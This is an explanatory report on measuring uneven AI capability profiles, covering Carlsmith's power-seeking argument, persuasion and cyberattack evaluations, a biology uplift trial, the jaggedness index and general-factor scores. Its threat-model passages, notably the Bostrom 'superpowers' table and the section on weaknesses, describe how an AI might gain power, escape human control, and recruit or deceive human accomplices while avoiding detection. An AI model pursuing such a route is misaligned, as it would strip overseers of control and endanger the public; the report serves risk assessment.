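In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. He defines a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. A group of smaller systems working together also counts if it can almost fully automate the tasks.

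This condition is weaker than AGI or superintelligence, because a system can meet it and still do badly at everything else. Carlsmith chose it to include any system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he accepts that some of these systems would not be very threatening. He knew of no good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. The relevant tasks can also change, since hacking, for example, confers power only in a world that runs on computers.

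Small changes in the wording of a capability condition can determine whether an uneven system meets it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's condition with the ability to perform many important tasks at or above human level. A system that outdid the best hackers but was poor at other work might meet Carlsmith's condition but would fail this one. A system that matched ordinary professionals at many jobs, without beating the best at any of them, would meet this condition but fail Carlsmith's.

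Carlsmith's argument also requires agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. DeepMind's AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness.

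These properties matter most when the threat is a system that seeks power without anyone intending it to. Misuse tends to require fewer abilities from the AI, because the person misusing it can supply the objective and much of the plan.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, he names six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world.

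| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
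| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom defines these superpowers relative to other agents nearby, so an AI system could lose one without getting any worse if its opponents acquired equally good tools.

Bostrom also claims that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to gain others. For instance, a system that was very good at AI research might build itself social skills. An AI could also get help from people. One that was good at hacking could steal money and hire specialists, and one that was good at manipulation could recruit researchers. If he is right, a dangerous system might need only one outstanding ability to begin with.

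But each of these conversions depends on further premises. To turn research skill into social skill, the system needs computing power and a way to tell whether a new version is more persuasive than the last. That test requires people, whereas a computer can check a program automatically. Improvements also have to build on one another fast enough, and the rough estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that those in AI research do not yet do so.

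An AI system can buy a skill it lacks only if somebody will sell it. Money can pay for programming, but it is much less likely to buy the trust of a government or an army. The system also has to acquire the skill before people notice missing funds or unexplained computer use and respond. Recognising what it lacks and planning how to get it already takes some strategic ability.

None of these premises is far-fetched, and a system with excellent research skills, plenty of computing power and a few undisturbed years might satisfy them all. But they need a separate argument for each conversion, because a high score in hacking doesn't show that a system can acquire the other five superpowers.

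### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI developers' safety frameworks also treat dangerous abilities separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. As OpenAI explained in August 2026, a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a high-level goal.

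OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level below Critical. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it was the first model to meet the threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when the company's own staff use it. These include encrypting copies of the model and monitoring that alerts people who can stop its work.

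In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not more capable overall than the company's existing Claude Fable 5. It treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. It also found that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and so did not cross the threshold for automated AI research.

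Some of these verdicts are close. Anthropic said in June that its CB-2 judgement on Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the same judgement on the later Mythos 5.1, describes the CB-2 question as whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. The review notes that Anthropic's answer depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations run by people.

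Setting a separate threshold for each ability can miss risks that come from combining abilities. Suppose the thresholds for cyber and persuasion are both 90, but some attack requires only 75 on each. A model that scores 80 on both stays below the thresholds but can still carry out the attack. A good framework therefore also has to test some combinations of abilities.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with expert persuaders. It covers four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI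 model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in their own performance was not statistically significant.

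The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

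In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers.

These results come close to satisfying Carlsmith's condition for persuasion, at least for short text conversations between strangers, but they are much weaker evidence of a superpower. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small decision, while taking over an institution would require persuading particular, possibly suspicious people to make large ones. But an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once and return to the same person every day, and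 the experiments did not test how much that would increase its influence.

### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test whether models can carry out a long attack. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

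AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

Even a modest success rate could be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But in the simulation, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks,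 but is not sure whether it can attack well-defended ones.

The test also does not show that the model outperforms the best human hackers, because the human baseline is an estimate of working time, not a measured success rate for a group of experts. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is a stronger claim because it concerns well-protected systems, but it is the developer's own assessment.

### Laboratory work

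Models also score very well on written tests of biology, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' safety classifiers. Participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

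The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

This is not strong evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success, had no effect or raised it substantially.

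The result shows that a high score on a written test can translate poorly into practical success. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching somebody do a procedure teaches things that text does not. Participants also struggled to get correct answers from the models on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer. Experts would probably be better at getting correct answers and at recognising wrong ones. The trial therefore provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams, and none about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

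### Whether weaknesses protect us

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives one argument for and one against the view that it is reassuring when systems with dangerous strengths also have obvious weaknesses.

The reassuring argument is that a highly jagged system may be a specialist, unable to carry out complex plans across several domains. It would depend on people for the tasks it cannot do, and they could notice a problem and stop it. Such a system would arguably be less likely to escape human control than one with the same strengths and no gaps. The tasks it cannot do would delay harm in the same way that economists' bottleneck tasks delay growth.

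However, Morris and colleagues describe the "Golem Problem", named after the creature of Jewish legend. A system might have superhuman ability in a narrow field but lack the common sense to use it safely. It could pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences, or help someone do harm without understanding the context.

Both arguments can be correct, because they concern different dangers. A lack of planning ability makes a deliberate takeover less likely but does nothing to prevent accidents, and a lack of common sense makes accidents more likely. Some weaknesses reduce neither danger. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts. The persuasion experiments suggest that these errors would reduce the model's influence only a little, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

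The main objection to the reassuring argument is that something else can fill the gaps. If human accomplices, tools or other models can supply a level *hᵢ* on each axis, the condition for completing a route becomes

max(xᵢ, hᵢ) ≥ tᵢ on every axis the route uses.

Suppose a route requires a score of 40 on the third axis, where system X scores 20. X fails alone, but an average person scores 50 and could do that part. So could another model, Y, which scores 55. Using X for the first two axes and Y for the third gives a combined profile of 99, 80 and 55, which dominates the human group even though X alone does not. Carlsmith's definition allows for this by counting many smaller systems as one.

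The formula makes such combinations look easier than they are, because it leaves out the difficulty of dividing the work between the partners and of each knowing when to rely on the other. Participants in the laboratory trial could do the physical work and had help from models with the relevant knowledge, yet they rarely completed the core tasks. An accomplice with years of laboratory experience would be much more useful, but such people are rarer and need the AI's help less.

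Human accomplices might also report the planned harm. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the plan stays secret 59% of the time with five accomplices but only 12% with twenty. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes would have to find accomplices and either persuade them or deceive them about what they were doing, while a terrorist group that already has trained members would not. Gaps in an AI system's abilities are therefore better protection against a system acting alone than against people misusing it.

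These weaknesses may also be temporary. AISI's second simulated network includes industrial control systems, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed to take over the network. It got stuck in the ordinary office part, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems. An improved version of the same model got past that early step and took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

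Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's capability floor as well as its strengths. They argue that catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, so a rising floor may mean that a model is becoming able to combine skills and carry out complex plans. They also expect a higher floor to make new dangerous strengths more likely. Both hypotheses are plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not test them.

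How informative a floor is also depends on which abilities it covers. Claude Opus 4.6 did very badly on ClockBench, yet it completed half the steps of AISI's simulated attack on average. A floor that included clock reading would have looked reassuringly low. To warn about cyberattacks, we would need the floor across the abilities that such an attack uses.

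## Choosing the axes and drawing a capability profile

The choice of axes affects a system's average score as well as its capability floor. Suppose a system scores 90 on algebra, 90 on geometry and 20 on reading diagrams, for an average of 67. The same system would average 55 if we merged algebra and geometry into one mathematics axis, or 90 if we left out diagrams. Anyone who draws a capability profile has to decide which abilities to list, how finely to divide them and which people to compare the system with.

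### Cognitive, practical and deployed axes

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of axes. Cognitive axes are broad mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. The leading psychological theories include about ten to twenty of them, enough to reveal gaps but few enough to show on one chart. The main weakness of cognitive axes is that a high score on a memory test may not mean a model will retain the information that matters in an actual job.

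Practical axes, such as writing, coding and social skills, are easier for users to interpret, and many existing benchmarks already measure them. But there is no natural list of practical skills. The American occupational database O\*NET lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. A shorter selection is somewhat arbitrary, and any list may become outdated as AI changes education and work.

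Deployed axes describe what people use AI for and how much economic value it produces. Policymakers care about both, but nobody can measure either until people have adopted a system. For example, an ability to attack power grids would not show up on a deployed axis until somebody had used it.

Researchers can connect cognitive axes to practical work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees to pick the five cognitive abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among them. Employees know what their own work requires, even if they may be bad at judging what an AI system can do. The researchers then used the points to weight each system's abilities. The resulting scores show which systems look more suitable for an activity, but they are not probabilities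 of success.

### Depth and breadth

A simpler approach is to rate only how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* combines these two ratings in a grid (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
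| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

"Levels of AGI" rates a general system at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the paper judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it rated them "Emerging AGI".

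Whether a system counts as Competent AGI depends on what percentage of tasks "most" means. A system that is Competent at 85 tasks out of 100 qualifies if the rule requires 80% of tasks, but not if it requires 90%. The researchers expect the percentage to be very high, though probably below 100, but they specify neither the percentage nor the list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that these decisions remain tied to the company that wrote the framework.

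The grid also has only two columns, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), also points out that generality alone is not enough for a technology to change a society. The technology must also improve over time, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary innovations.

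More degrees of generality make the breadth rating finer, but they don't show where the gaps are. Two systems tested on the same 100 tasks could each be Competent at 85 and fail at a completely different 15. We need a profile with named axes to tell them apart.

### Axes from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its axes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test scores. Its standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, and it tests ten domains, each worth up to 10% of a total "AGI Score".

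| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

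The total depends heavily on weighting the domains equally. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If the first three domains counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, it would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a zero on memory storage could still total 90% despite being badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

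The scheme is a list of tasks that people grade by hand using the best tests available, so two graders may disagree. No domain can contribute more than 10%, however far a system exceeds an educated adult. The total therefore measures how much of the human range a system covers and does not register superhuman ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that compensate for weaknesses and make a system look more general than it is. For example, developers can put an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can consider at once, because the model cannot store what it learns. This takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. Models also search external documents to make up for unreliable recall of facts.

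Whether a contortion matters depends on what we want to know. The models that improved at *Earthborne Rangers* kept notes between games, which Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call a contortion. But people keep notes too, and a firm may not care where the memory is stored as long as the work gets done, though it should care if the notes will eventually become too long to use.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts work, and a model tested without its tools would not perform as it does in use. The researchers acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

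DeepMind's framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also use ten axes, but different ones. GPT-5's three best domains on their AGI Score were knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which make up 30% of the score. None of these is a separate faculty in DeepMind's framework, which places knowledge of the world under memory. The same model could therefore look considerably more jagged on one chart than on the other.

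Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools.
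3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty of the estimate.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer people on all ten at once. A system exactly at the median on every faculty matches a person on all of them only if that person is at or below the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, about one person in a thousand would meet that condition (0.5¹⁰). If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would.

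Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* profiles only hypothetical systems. Good tests are still scarce for several of its ten faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition. The paper announced a public competition to design tests for five of the ten.

### Rating the tasks as well as the systems

We can't tell from a percentile whether a system will succeed at a particular task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by measuring what each task demands. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales, with written descriptions of levels from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

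A well-known psychological test that asks where Sally will look for a marble Anne moved while Sally was away might demand level 4 on understanding other minds and level 0 on quantitative reasoning. A language model used the written descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers checked a sample of such ratings against human judgements. They then gave questions to 15 AI models and calculated each model's ability score on every scale from how often it succeeded at each level of demand.

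Suppose a system's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question requires (0, 4, 1, 0). The abilities add up to 9 and the requirements to only 5, but the system should fail because it has 2 on the second scale, where the question requires 4. A system has to meet the requirement on every scale, which is also the condition for completing a route to catastrophe. Comparing the scales one by one predicts the failure and shows which ability is too low.

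A statistical model trained on each system's past results makes the predictions. The ADeLe Team, in an essay recommending the method, reports its accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the 15 AI models, accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the statistical model had not been trained on. The predictions are good but far from certain, and the strongest system tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now well out of date.

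The scale for amount of work distinguishes long tasks from hard ones. If a system gets 95% of simple additions right, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A benchmark that bundles ten additions into one question would make the system look worse at arithmetic than it is.

The team also found that benchmarks often don't measure what their designers claim. For nine of the 14 benchmarks it analysed, none of the claimed abilities passed its check. A test called "reasoning" may therefore not be a good measure for a reasoning axis.

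The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of axes matters fairly little if researchers then check which ones predict success. However, this check can miss abilities that are important elsewhere, because an ability that none of the test questions requires cannot help predict the results.

Prunty and colleagues had a related problem when they applied the method to 18 abilities they chose themselves. They dropped two because the AI models that rated the questions disagreed about how much of those abilities each question required. Many of the remaining 16 tended to appear in the same questions, so they merged them into eight. If questions always require planning and memory together, evaluators cannot tell which of the two a system lacks.

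Even with well-separated axes, we have to know how abilities combine. Prunty and colleagues subtract the task's demand from the system's ability on each axis to get a margin *m*, and convert the combined margin *z* into a probability of success, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a task uses two abilities, with margins of +3 and −1. If a strength can compensate for a weakness, *z* is the average, +1, and the system succeeds 73% of the time. If the weaker ability is a bottleneck, *z* is −1, and it succeeds 27% of the time. Their full formula allows for cases in between.

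### Choosing the human baseline

The schemes compare AI systems with different groups of people. *Levels of AGI* uses percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent English speakers. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. If one such adult in a thousand is a surgeon, an AI system could reach the 99th percentile in surgical knowledge and still know less than every surgeon.

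Evaluators can easily switch comparison groups by mistake, from people who have a skill to people in general. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it draws better than most people. Under their own rule, they should have compared it with people who know how to draw.

The human baseline also depends on which tools people may use. For a self-driving car, Morris and colleagues suggest a comparison with drivers who have modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. A comparison with unaided drivers would overstate the car's relative safety.

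Small samples add error. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 23 points and only ten people take it, their average could be 14 points too high or too low. An average that is too low can make an AI system look better than typical people when it is worse.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Reporting these details would let readers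 judge a baseline's quality, although it would not fix a poor one.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose an index that summarises how uneven a profile is relative to the human pattern. The calculation has three steps.

The first is to convert each score into a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average. If a system scores *xᵢ* on task *i*, and people have an average of *μᵢ* and a standard deviation of *σᵢ*, then

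zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

The next step is to clip the z-scores at a limit *C*, such as 3. Anything above 3 becomes 3, and anything below −3 becomes −3:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, zᵢ)).

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks, where *z̄′* is their average:

J = √((1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²).

A system has a *J* of zero if it is equally far above humans on every task, or equally far below them on every task.

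The researchers illustrate the index with two Google models and two tests: the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the AIME, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02.

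Neither score needs clipping. Their average is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from it, so *J* = 1.50. With only two tasks, *J* is always half the gap between their scores.

| | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 z-score | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the one where its predecessor was weak, so *J* fell by 0.60. Morris and colleagues describe this as becoming smoother. They use the two tests only to illustrate the method.

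The example also shows how a baseline can distort the index. The AIME baseline comes from people who qualified for the exam, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle baseline is an ordinary human average. If typical adults averaged 1 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented figures), Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be 8.1, clipped to 3, and *J* would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

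A perfectly smooth score also doesn't mean that a system resembles an individual person, because the baseline averages many people who each have strengths and weaknesses. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, a typical person's *J* over many axes is about √(1 − 0.5) = 0.71. We need to know the usual range for individuals before calling an AI system's *J* unusually high.

### What the index and the axes leave out

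Very different systems can have the same index. Consider two profiles on five axes, (3, 3, 3, 3, −3) and (−3, −3, −3, −3, 3). The first has an average of 1.8, so four scores are 1.2 away from the average and one is 4.8 away. This gives

J = √((4 × 1.2² + 4.8²)/5) = √5.76 = 2.4.

The second profile has an average of −1.8 and the same distances, so its *J* is also 2.4. But the first system is far better than people at nearly everything, and the second is far worse. Reporting the average along with *J* would distinguish them, but it would not show which axis is the exception. Whether a system's one weakness is hacking or reading clocks matters a great deal for safety.

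Clipping prevents one extreme score from dominating the index, but it hides how far above humans a system is. With a limit of 3, a score four standard deviations above the human average looks the same as one forty above. Clipping can also make a growing gap between abilities look like a shrinking one. If a system's z-scores on two abilities go from 3.5 and −1 to 10 and 0.5, the gap widens from 4.5 to 9.5. But the clipped scores go from 3 and −1 to 3 and 0.5, so *J* falls from 2 to 1.25 and the system looks smoother than before.

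A test's maximum score can also limit how far above humans a model can score. A perfect score on the AIME is a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is 1.57. A model that got everything right on both would still have a *J* of 0.47, only because the average human score is more standard deviations below perfect on the AIME than on ARC-AGI-1. Fixing this requires tests and scales that extend beyond the best human performance.

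The axes can hide more than the index does. *Levels of AGI* mentions abilities that people lack but a superhuman system might have, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. If no human can do a task, the human standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. In their later paper, Morris and colleagues warn that cognitive axes may lead us to look only for human-like strengths and weaknesses.

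Human tests may also overlook abilities that nearly all people share. Employers rarely check whether applicants can recognise everyday objects, because almost everyone can. Prunty and colleagues point out that we cannot assume an AI system has these abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* similarly warns against assuming that an exam designed for people is a useful test of a fluent language model.

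A profile of mental abilities can miss important differences between AI systems and people. An AI system can hold thousands of persuasive conversations at once, which no person can do, but neither *A Definition of AGI* nor DeepMind's framework has an axis for this. A system could gain much of its influence through such conversations without any change in its profile.

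## Can one number summarise many abilities?

A capability profile gives a separate score for each ability, but most rankings of AI models give each model a single number. How much information that number leaves out depends on whether abilities are correlated across models. If the models that were best at mathematics were also best at coding and at reading diagrams, one number would describe nearly all the differences between them. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century.

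### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single variable, *g* or general intelligence, explained the pattern. A general factor is a statistical variable like this that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

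A common way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis. It searches for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers, and this sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If there are *K* tests and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

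(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

Ten tests with correlations of 0.5 with one another give a share of 55%, while ten unrelated tests give 10%. But five tests with the same correlations give 60%, so the share also depends on the number of tests. Percentages from different sets of tests are therefore only roughly comparable.

A large general factor does not prove that one ability causes all the scores. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a real mental capacity that would explain it. The pattern could also arise if each test draws on many small abilities, some of them shared between tests, or if abilities help one another develop, as reading builds vocabulary.

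AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. They thought this figure was probably inflated because their tests were similar. They did not call the factor artificial general intelligence, because they would expect that to show up on spatial tests as well as verbal ones. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the factor is more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to solve new problems. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, later analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation.

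### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns this regularity into a score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

- *C* is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI after a change of units.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
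- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high if scores climb quickly once models approach the benchmark's difficulty, and low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

In the paper's original units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 2 but different slopes. The formula predicts these scores:

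| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with slope 1 | 40% | 66% |
| Benchmark with slope 4 | 17% | 93% |

The difference in capability is the same in both rows, but it is worth 26 points on one benchmark and 76 on the other.

The formula comes from item response theory, a family of models that estimates test-takers' abilities and test difficulties jointly from scores. Examiners developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model B only a hard one, and model M both. Suppose also that all slopes are 1 and the easy test has difficulty 0. A scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1. M scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. M scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3. B scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. B is therefore two units ahead of A, although they have no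 test in common.

A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

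Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but many developers publish only averages, so the ECI treats each benchmark as one large question. As a result, Ho and colleagues point out, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much without adding any information about the models.

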